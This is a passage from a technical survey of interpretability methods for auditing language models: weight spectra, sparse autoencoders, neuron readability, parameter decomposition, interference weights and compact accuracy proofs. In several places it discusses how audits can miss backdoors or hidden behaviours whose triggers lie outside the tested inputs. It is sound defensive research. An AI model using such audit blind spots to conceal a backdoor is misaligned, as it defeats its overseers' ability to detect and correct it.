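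When Jha and Reagen widened feed-forward layers, they mostly added directions with little variance. This held in models with 70 million and 250 million parameters. These weak directions could be noise, or they could carry meaning. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that many concepts lie mainly in weak directions, although it measures strength by the spectrum of a different matrix.

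The study took 27 word-level contrasts, such as male and female or country and capital, and calculated the average difference between a model's final-layer activations for the two sides. This gave one direction per concept. The study compared each direction with the spectrum of the unembedding matrix, which converts final activations into a score for each token. Starting from the matrix's strongest direction, it added directions until they held half of the concept's energy, then recorded the share of the matrix's variance they covered. Averaged over 17 models, this share was 93% for concepts and 76% for random directions.

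The pattern is common but not universal. In the two Llama 3.2 models, there was essentially no difference between concepts and random directions. In OLMoE, a model made of many small expert networks, concepts reached the halfway point at 62% and random directions at 74%, so the concepts lay in the stronger directions.

Subtracting the activations for paired words cancels whatever the words share, including strong components, so the subtraction alone could have caused the pattern. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with SAE directions and linear probes, and they report the same tendency. Their scores are negative when energy lies in weak directions. The probes for Qwen2.5-3B averaged −0.185, only slightly below the −0.175 for random directions in that model, so this part of the evidence is weak.

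They also tested whether the strong directions carry grammar. Pushing activations along the strongest tenth of directions disrupted text more than pushing along the weakest tenth in three of five models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. In six of eight models, a classifier identified parts of speech slightly better from the strongest tenth than from the weakest, by at most five percentage points. It did much worse with either group than with the full activations, so grammatical information is spread over the whole spectrum.

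An auditor who kept only the strongest directions of the output matrix would probably lose much of the information about simple concepts in most of these models. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the spectrum of the activations might give a different result, and they did not test concepts such as honesty or planning. Their finding is also compatible with the successful audits that used the leading directions of a weight update. Subtracting the base model's weights removes most of the structure that dominates their spectrum, so a new behaviour can stand out in the difference even if it would be weak in the whole model.

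### Adapter rank and the number of active features

Nominal rank would be a rough guide to how much a fine-tune adds if higher rank meant more features. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) tested this relationship by training Gemma-2-9B adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the same 10,000 instructions. At six layers, he subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and trained an SAE on the differences.

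| Nominal rank | Active features per token, layer 5 | Layer 18 | Layer 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 30.3 |
| 8 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 33.7 |
| 16 | 11.3 | 16.8 | 35.0 |
| 32 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 41.7 |

An eightfold increase in rank raised the number of active features at layer 38 by 38%, and the increase at layer 5 was smaller. Even the rank-4 adapter activated about 30 features per token at layer 38. Rank limits the change to each weight matrix, but the adapter changed four matrices in every layer, and the effects of these changes add up and pass through nonlinear steps. The higher-rank adapters also fitted their training data better, so the extra features may reflect how much the adapters learned rather than their rank.

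Prasanth K also compared each new feature's direction with all 16,384 directions in an existing SAE for the base model and recorded the closest match. The median cosine similarity of these matches was about 0.066 at every rank. He concludes that higher rank adds features but doesn't make their directions any more novel.

However, the measure could hardly have given a different result. The study treats zero as the cosine expected by chance, which is right for one pair of random directions but not for the best of 16,384 matches. In 3,584 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.066, the same as the observed value. By this measure, the features were already as novel as random vectors at rank 4. Many of the SAE's directions may have stayed close to their random starting values, in which case their novelty would be weak evidence about the adapter.

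The base model's SAE also reconstructed the differences with an error larger than the signal at every layer and rank. This is a reason for auditors to be cautious about using a base model's SAE to study a fine-tuned model. But the SAE was trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them, so the result doesn't show that it would fail on the adapted model's ordinary activations.

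### Reading neurons instead of features

Researchers make all these counts on the assumption that neurons are too tangled to study directly. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In a famous example, a vision model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. When he re-examined the example, he found no later neuron that did so.

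In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

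Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

Anthropic published related evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on seemingly unrelated text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

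They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could read the computation even though it was distributed. This is some of the most direct evidence that distributed computations aren't necessarily hard to audit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base models, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

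A model can have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and a large model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the directions must overlap even if every neuron has only one function. The new evidence challenges the claim that an auditor has to untangle that overlap before understanding anything in the model.

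### More neurons in larger models

Even if each neuron is easy to understand, the full explanation could still be long. Cammarata trained versions of a vision model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that they were broadly readable at every size, but that their neurons became more specific as the models grew. A small model might have one neuron for cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

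inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for a single prediction. The test keeps the most active neurons at each token, sets the others to zero, and finds the smallest share that raises the loss by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

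| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows a smaller absolute increase. The number of active neurons is also not the same as the length of an explanation, because one description of a neuron covers every token on which it is active, and many neurons may follow a common pattern. Still, in all four families the larger models used more neurons for each prediction, although the number grew more slowly than model size.

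## Splitting weights into simple mechanisms

A model uses only some of its neurons for any one prediction. Similarly, a full-rank weight matrix could be the sum of many simple mechanisms, only a few of which act on any one input. An auditor would then have to read only those few to explain the model's response to that input, whatever the rank of the matrix.

Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix is the sum of 100 equally strong rank-one parts, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with perpendicular input directions v and perpendicular output directions u. Its stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all 100, the maximum. But each part affects the output only when the input has a component along its input direction v. If each input mixes only three of these directions, three parts produce the entire output, and the auditor reads 600 numbers for that input instead of 10,000.

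If each input mixed 60 directions instead, the matrix and its spectrum would be the same, but the active parts would contain 12,000 numbers, more than the matrix. The number of active parts depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so it cannot be determined from the matrix alone. The saving also applies only to one input at a time, because all 100 parts together contain 20,000 numbers, twice as many as the matrix.

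### Why singular vectors may not be mechanisms

In 2022, researchers tried treating each singular direction of a weight matrix as a mechanism. They decomposed matrices from GPT-2 models and multiplied each direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens that direction promotes. In the later layers, they judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions highly interpretable. One attention head had separate directions for writing, for recordings, and for journals and newspapers. But the strongest direction often just promoted common words, and the method never worked on the matrices that determine where attention goes.

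A readable list of words does not show that a direction is a separate mechanism. Singular directions must be perpendicular, and there are never more of them than the rank of the matrix. Mechanisms can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions. Take three mechanisms in a plane, each of which reads one direction and writes back along it, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Their sum is

v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ = 1.5 × identity

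Singular value decomposition returns two directions instead of three. Both singular values are 1.5, so any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is an equally valid result. Two perpendicular mechanisms of strength 1.5 would also produce the same matrix, so the weights alone do not determine how many mechanisms there are.

### Three requirements for a decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore choose the parts by how the network uses them. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, puts all of a network's weights into one long vector and writes it as a sum of components of the same length. A component can include weights from any layer. Training pushes the components to meet three requirements:

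1. They add up to the original weights. The penalty is the mean squared difference.
2. Few of them are needed for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, adds up only the top few, and runs the network with the resulting weights. The penalty is the difference from the original output.
3. Each active component is simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers.

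Exact rank changes only in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Braun and colleagues instead raise each singular value to a power between 0 and 1 and penalise the sum. With a power of 1/2, a component with an energy of 1 has a penalty of 1 if all the energy is in one direction. If the energy is spread equally over four directions, each singular value is 0.5 and the penalty is 4 × √0.5, or about 2.83. The penalty applies to each component separately, so the whole matrix can still have full rank without an additional penalty.

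They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. The method found one component for each feature in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions, and one for each function in a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. It also found one for each function when they extended the second network over several layers, where single components spanned more than one layer. An auditor who decomposed each matrix separately would have found only fragments of these mechanisms.

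The method needs too much memory for larger networks because every component has as many parameters as the whole network. Splitting a model with 67 million parameters into 10,000 components would require storing 670 billion numbers.

### Cheaper parts and random tests

Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor from later in 2025, makes each part a rank-one piece of a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans layers has to be reassembled from its pieces. The method also trains a function that rates how important each part is for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, so a part rated 1 stays at full strength and a part rated 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. It penalises any resulting change in the model's output.

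Setting the unimportant parts to random strengths is a stricter test than switching them all off together. If they were only switched off, a decomposition could contain a separate part for every training example, with only that part marked as important for that example, and reproduce every output without describing the network. Random strengths reveal this problem because the made-up parts interfere with one another when they are partly on.

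*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the method to transformers. The test network had learned to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the token that followed it. Five of its six query, key and value matrices needed only one part each. The sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, needed 11, with about five active at once. This set was smaller than the one found by keeping the strongest singular directions. The decomposed network's outputs were almost the same as the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably.

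They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The model used 96 parts to process them. Suppressing one or two of these parts in the first feed-forward layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport. With so little data, the 96 parts cover only a tiny share of what the model does.

### Decomposing a small language model

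In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer language model, which contain about 28 million of its 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for whichever strengths of the unimportant parts change the output most, and trains against them, because random strengths had greatly underestimated how much the output could change.

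It also adds a penalty based on a second measure of simplicity, because a rank-one part can still combine more than one mechanism. For example, two mechanisms with the same output direction, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. The penalty favors splitting a part that is active on many inputs into parts that are each active on fewer. Even so, some parts appeared to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input lay along the positive or negative side of their direction.

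The team allowed 38,912 parts, but the model used about 10,000, with an average of 205 active at each token. The 24 matrices could have a combined rank of 18,432, so the parts in use did not outnumber the dimensions overall, although the method allowed them to. When the team varied the number of parts allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 under a stricter definition of use. The count is therefore less arbitrary than counts from sparse autoencoders, which can keep rising as the dictionary grows.

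These figures resemble the example of 100 parts with three active. A set of 205 parts contains 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices the parts come from. That is 1–3% of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. All 10,000 parts together contain 15 to 38 million numbers, so a complete list of the parts might be no shorter than the weights.

But the active parts do not fully account for the model's performance. The table gives the average loss on ordinary text with only the active parts running, and the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss.

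| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The unimportant parts can also do much more damage in combination than these averages suggest. The KL divergence between the output probabilities and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, since a search can exploit random noise in circuits that play almost no part in normal use, but they have no firm rule for how much is enough.

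Some of the parts are good evidence that a distributed computation can be simple. Several attention heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. One part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both spread over several heads, produce most of this behaviour. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. An auditor who examined one head at a time would have found several partial mechanisms instead of one.

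### Six parts or 150

The number of parts an auditor must read also depends on how reliable the explanation has to be. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with 59% probability. The smallest set of parts the team found that still made this prediction had only six. Some of these pass on to the next word the information that a princess is female, and the others detect the verb and favour a pronoun. This circuit gives "her" a probability of 90%, higher than the full model does.

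That is a warning sign, and the explanation also failed a stricter test, in which the search chose the strengths of the parts left out and the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A circuit trained to withstand the search had 150 parts, and the probability still fell to 44%. The matching circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 parts, 95 of them shared with the first circuit. The team traced the main routes through these circuits but did not try to explain every part.

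Reading 150 parts is a lot of work for a single pronoun in a four-layer model, but they are a small share of the total. Many of them also recur in similar sentences, so an auditor would not have to start again for each sentence.

### Larger models

In a forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai found otherwise in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). They decomposed one matrix in each of three larger models, then gave a language model five passages, four that activated the same part and one that activated a different part. The table shows how often the language model picked the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

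| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's own output | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their method links each part to a feature in the model's activations, using a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's. It also trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

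The comparison may put VPD at a disadvantage, since the developers of a rival method ran it and used single matrices instead of a whole model. But when Cao and colleagues ignored weak activations, a step that had raised VPD's scores in the original work, its scores on the two larger models stayed near chance.

The new method scores better, but nothing in its training requires the parts to add up to the original weights, or the output to be preserved when unimportant parts are partly on. This makes the parts less certain to be the model's own mechanisms, though they are easier to read. The team also chose the number of parts active per matrix, 32 on average, so that number isn't evidence of how many mechanisms the models use.

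So far, the team has applied the method to only one whole model, GPT-2 Small, using 442,368 parts. Some of these parts matched known steps in how the model chooses a name to complete a sentence, and removing one query part and one key part suppressed the expected attention pattern. Both teams suggest decomposing the changes made by fine-tuning, which would help more directly with finding hidden behaviours, but neither has done so yet.

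### Interference weights

Even an auditor who knew all of a model's features would find many connections between them that serve no purpose. Suppose a network should pass on three features unchanged but has only two dimensions. The ideal table of connections is the identity, with three ones and six zeros. If the network stores the features in directions 120 degrees apart, the actual connections are:

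| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only A is active, at strength 1, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two errors to zero. If A and B are both active at strength 1, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the unwanted connections that cause these errors interference weights.

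Low rank causes the clutter here. The ideal table has rank three and three non-zero entries, while the actual one has rank two and nine non-zero entries. Compressing a sparse computation into fewer dimensions lowers its rank but makes the connections between features harder to read.

Olah, Turner and Conerly trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. The networks in each pair had matching useful connections but different interference weights, which are connections that don't benefit the model. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of connection overlapped in size, so an auditor can't remove the interference simply by discarding small connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights because the model gains nothing from them, but they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference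 helps explain why altered inputs can fool a model. If so, a guarantee that covers such inputs would have to account for interference.

Olah and colleagues also question whether weights are sums of mechanisms. Suppose a network stores two features as positive and negative values in one dimension and must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, while two mechanisms with weights of 2 would add up to 4. A decomposition could count this as one shared mechanism, but that is less natural when two mechanisms share a weight only partly.

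### Whether interference helps or harms

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated all of its about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They asked how much each connection changes the model's predictions and whether removing it makes those predictions better or worse.

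The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the predictions slightly worse whenever it has an effect. Connections like this arise because the model's 4,096 tokens have to share only 256 dimensions.

The connections with the largest effects on predictions were overwhelmingly helpful, and the most influential helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Among connections with moderate effects, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But keeping only 1%, roughly as many numbers as the original model has, badly damaged performance, so many connections that have little effect individually have a large combined effect.

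In a random sample, 48% of connections helped on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of connections (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. Both counts exceed the model's 2.9 million parameters, so even an ideal filter would leave an auditor with a long explanation, at least in terms of these features. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of units would give a sparser description.

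### Parameters that do not count

Some parameters are degenerate, meaning they add to a network's size but not to its computation. For example, if a network computes a × b × x, only the product of a and b matters, so values of 2 and 3 give the same result as 1 and 6. The two factors of a LoRA adapter are degenerate for the same reason.

Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards as the weights change can miss some of the parameters that matter. This count is the rank of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Suppose the loss rises as w² for one parameter and as w⁴ for another. The loss has no curvature at zero in the second parameter, so the count leaves it out, although changing it also raises the loss.

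The local learning coefficient, which Turner and colleagues discuss as an alternative, measures how much the parameters can vary without raising the loss much. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is the coefficient. For d ordinary parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ is an effective parameter count. For a single parameter w, a loss of w² allows a range proportional to ε^(1/2), so the count is 1. If the loss is w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the count is 1/2 instead of 0. Researchers have measured the coefficient for individual attention heads and used its changes during training to detect new stages of learning.

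Parameter decomposition can also show how little of a matrix a model uses. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the second layer's query matrix has 589,824 entries, but only 15 of the parts it was split into were in use, and describing those parts takes about 23,000 numbers in total.

Both approaches judge importance on a particular set of inputs, so, like sparse autoencoders, they can overlook a backdoor whose trigger never appears there.

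## Explanation length in two small networks with proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, unlike a test on chosen inputs. A proof also has a measurable length, so researchers can check whether concentrated computations take less work to verify.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that a network's average accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates b from the network's weights, with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. The record is far longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in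 the run, and its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

Two proofs are always available: one that accuracy is at least zero, which takes no computation, and one that establishes the exact accuracy by running the network on every input. An explanation is useful if it leads to a bound well above zero with far less computation than testing every input. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program must assume the worst case, so a vague or inaccurate explanation leads to a low bound.

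### A transformer that picks the largest number

The network in the main experiment takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, 32 dimensions and no feed-forward layer. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to test them all and compare each bound with the true accuracy.

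The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head scores each number by its size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

A 64 × 64 matrix contains the attention score for every pair of query and key numbers. Its first singular value is about 7,800 and its second is about 13. The first singular vector on the query side is nearly constant, because the score hardly depends on the query. The one on the key side rises steadily with the size of the key. This dominant direction is therefore easy to explain.

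### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The team wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The first big reduction in computation is possible because the output is a weighted average of what the attention head copies from each number, plus a small direct contribution from the last number. If the network is right on inputs containing only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on inputs that mix several others. The program therefore needs to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

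The program further reduces computation by treating all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable and assuming the worst case for them. They receive so little attention that this usually makes little difference to the result. The program counts the network as wrong on any input where another number is too close to the largest, which was about 6.9% of inputs for one network.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
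|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as interchangeable | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replace the attention matrix with its leading directions | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, bounding errors by singular values alone | 4 million | 28.4% |

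Separating out averages doubles the bound without making the proof longer. Suppose a sum has two terms, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always zero, but a program that finds the worst case of each term separately gets −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first term and y = 10 for the second. If it first moves the part that depends on y from one term to the other, the two cancel. The same step works in the transformer because some terms vary mainly with one of the numbers.

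Replacing the attention matrix with its leading directions makes that part of the calculation grow more slowly as the network gets bigger. It did not shorten the proof as a whole, because the copying matrix still takes most of the computation. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound that matrix without multiplying it out.

The copying matrix also has the higher rank. A perfect copying table for 64 numbers has a rank of at least 63, but the network has only 32 dimensions, so the trained matrix has many irregular unwanted entries, much like interference weights. This irregularity lengthens the explanation, rather than high rank itself, since a perfect table would be as easy to describe as the identity matrix.

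The proofs also work for longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. Checking combinations of three numbers instead proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

These bounds apply only to average accuracy, and an auditor would want a stronger guarantee. A bound of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million four-number inputs without a guarantee, and any of them could trigger a backdoor.

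### Tighter bounds when one direction dominates

For proofs that keep only the first direction of the attention matrix, the team compared the bound with the ratio of the first singular value to the second. The ratio averaged 620 with a standard deviation of 130. Among proofs of the same kind and length, bounds were tighter for networks with higher ratios. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the bound rose by about two percentage points for every 100 added to the ratio, and the ratio explained 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. For networks with longer inputs or more numbers to choose from, the ratio explained between 22% and 42%.

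This is the clearest evidence that a spectral measure can predict how hard an audit will be. The networks have the same architecture, task and training procedure, so the usual confounding factors are absent, and anyone can recalculate the number that measures difficulty.

However, part of the correlation follows from the proof method. The proofs keep the first direction and bound the remainder by its size, so they must be looser when the second direction is stronger. A proof that used some other regularity, such as the single rule behind a perfect copying table, would not depend on the relative strength of the two directions.

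Stable rank would not have been a useful predictor here. The matrix has at most 32 non-zero singular values, and all but the first are tiny, so its stable rank lies between 1 and about 1.0001 in a typical network. An auditor would have to report it to five or more decimal places to tell the networks apart. The second direction has only about three millionths of the first direction's energy, but its strength affects what the team can prove.

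Across all the strategies, proofs that rely on more understanding are shorter but give looser bounds, because any simplification loses some detail. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound only among proofs of the same kind.

### How small errors add up

The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. In one network, the team removed the leading directions from each and multiplied the remainders together. Entries in the same row of the resulting matrix differed by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score on the same scale, so these differences are too small to change which of two neighbouring numbers scores higher.

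A short proof has to avoid multiplying the four matrices, so the team tried to bound the remainder from the separate matrices. The last column gives each result as the number of steps between neighbouring whole numbers that would produce the same difference in score.

| How the error is bounded | Largest possible difference | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and check every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
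| Use an inequality designed for differences within a row | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Apply the row inequality to each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With an error of 1.5 steps, the proof can still show that the network distinguishes most numbers. With an error of 390 steps, it would show nothing, because the error is larger than the whole range from 0 to 63.

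The bounds grow because multiplying the largest singular values assumes that each matrix's strongest output direction aligns with the next matrix's strongest input direction. The four remainders look like random noise, so their strongest directions do not align. But the program cannot rule out such an alignment without multiplying the matrices.

The gap between the bound and the true value widens with each matrix in the product. In the units used earlier, a large noise matrix has a largest singular value of about 2. Multiplying these values for ten independent noise matrices gives a bound of 1,024, but the largest singular value of their product is about 5.3.

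Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. One response they suggest is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, but an auditor who did this would lose the guarantee.

### A network that adds by approximating an integral

A second small network spreads its computation over hundreds of neurons, yet one formula explains most of it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two whole numbers modulo 59, so the total returns to 0 after 58. The attention in these networks is fixed, so a feed-forward layer with 512 neurons does the computation.

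Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle. The number a becomes a point at angle ka, where k is one of a few frequencies the network learned. The attention layer averages the points for a and b, and this average lies in the direction k(a + b)/2 or the opposite direction. The feed-forward layer must then double the angle to get k(a + b), which also removes the ambiguity, since opposite directions give the same angle when doubled. Nobody had explained how the neurons double the angle.

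Yip and colleagues found three regularities:

- Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and affects the output mainly at the same frequency.
- Each neuron has an input phase φ, the angle at which it is most active, and an output phase that is almost exactly 2φ.
- The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread around the whole circle.

To see why this works, write θ for the angle of the correct answer, k(a + b), and ignore the length of the averaged point, which is the same for all the neurons. A neuron with phase φ has activity ReLU(cos(θ/2 − φ)). It adds this activity, multiplied by cos(kc − 2φ), to the score of each possible answer c. The total score is

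S(c) = Σ ReLU(cos(θ/2 − φ)) × cos(kc − 2φ)

where the sum covers all the neurons with that frequency. The ReLU of a cosine is itself a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + (1/2) cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + …

When the phases are evenly spaced and numerous, multiplying by cos(kc − 2φ) and adding up cancels almost everything except the cos 2x wave, which has the matching period. With n neurons, what remains is

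S(c) ≈ (n/3π) cos(θ − kc) = (n/3π) cos(k(a + b − c))

This score is highest when c is the correct sum. Five neurons are enough to show the effect. The table lists what each neuron adds to the score of the correct answer when θ = 0.

| Phase φ | Activity | Multiplier for the correct answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 72° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
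| 216° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The total is 0.50, close to the 0.53 that the formula predicts. An answer whose angle is off by α gets a total of 0.50 × cos α. Two of the five neurons lower the score of the correct answer, so an auditor who examined the neurons one at a time would not see that the network is adding.

As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral over all phases. Yip and colleagues interpret the layer as estimating that integral by adding the areas of rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron.

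With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 99.4% as much as the right one, which is too close to separate them clearly. The network studied most closely uses four frequencies, and only the correct answer scores highest on all of them. Each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency. This helps when the points for a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the circle's center and gives only a weak signal.

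### The bounds for modular addition

Yip and colleagues used the rectangles to bound the layer's error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers without testing each pair. The curve's slope is at most 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve and the top of the rectangle differ by at most 2x. The bound is the sum of these maximum differences and a term for output phases that are not exactly 2φ, and computing it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. This argument covers the absolute-value part of the ReLU. The rest is linear and easy to handle separately.

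| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Any bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures something, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times the true error. The proof adds up the errors of all the rectangles as if none cancelled, when in reality an excess in one place partly cancels a shortfall in the next. The bounds also apply only to the size of the layer's error, so they do not guarantee that the network adds correctly.

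The explanation fits some networks better than others. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different starting points, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. In 78 of those 100, the output phase was also close to twice the input phase at every main frequency. Of the 358 network-frequency pairs in the 100 networks, 82% had actual errors below 0.1, and the median proved bound for that 82% was 0.40.

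The phases do not need to be evenly spaced. In the main network, the gaps between neighbouring phases at one frequency averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as irregular as random phases would be. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a closely related network with random phases gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, because each neuron contributes a small bounded amount and the fluctuations average out. Spreading the computation over more neurons therefore makes the formula more accurate without making it longer.

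This network spreads its computation across many neurons, but its main weight matrices have low rank. All the neurons at one frequency read and write combinations of a single cosine and a single sine, so four frequencies need only about eight dimensions. The network is therefore good evidence that a computation spread over many neurons can have a short explanation, but it isn't evidence about computations that need high-rank matrices.

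The network also shows how two sets of weights with the same spectrum can differ in how hard they are to explain. Shuffling the output weights among neurons that share a frequency would leave the singular values of the input and output weights unchanged. But each neuron's output phase would no longer be twice its input phase, so the neurons' contributions would mostly cancel and the network would no longer add. Describing what it computed instead might require listing the phases of all the neurons.

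### Effective rank when a network starts to generalise

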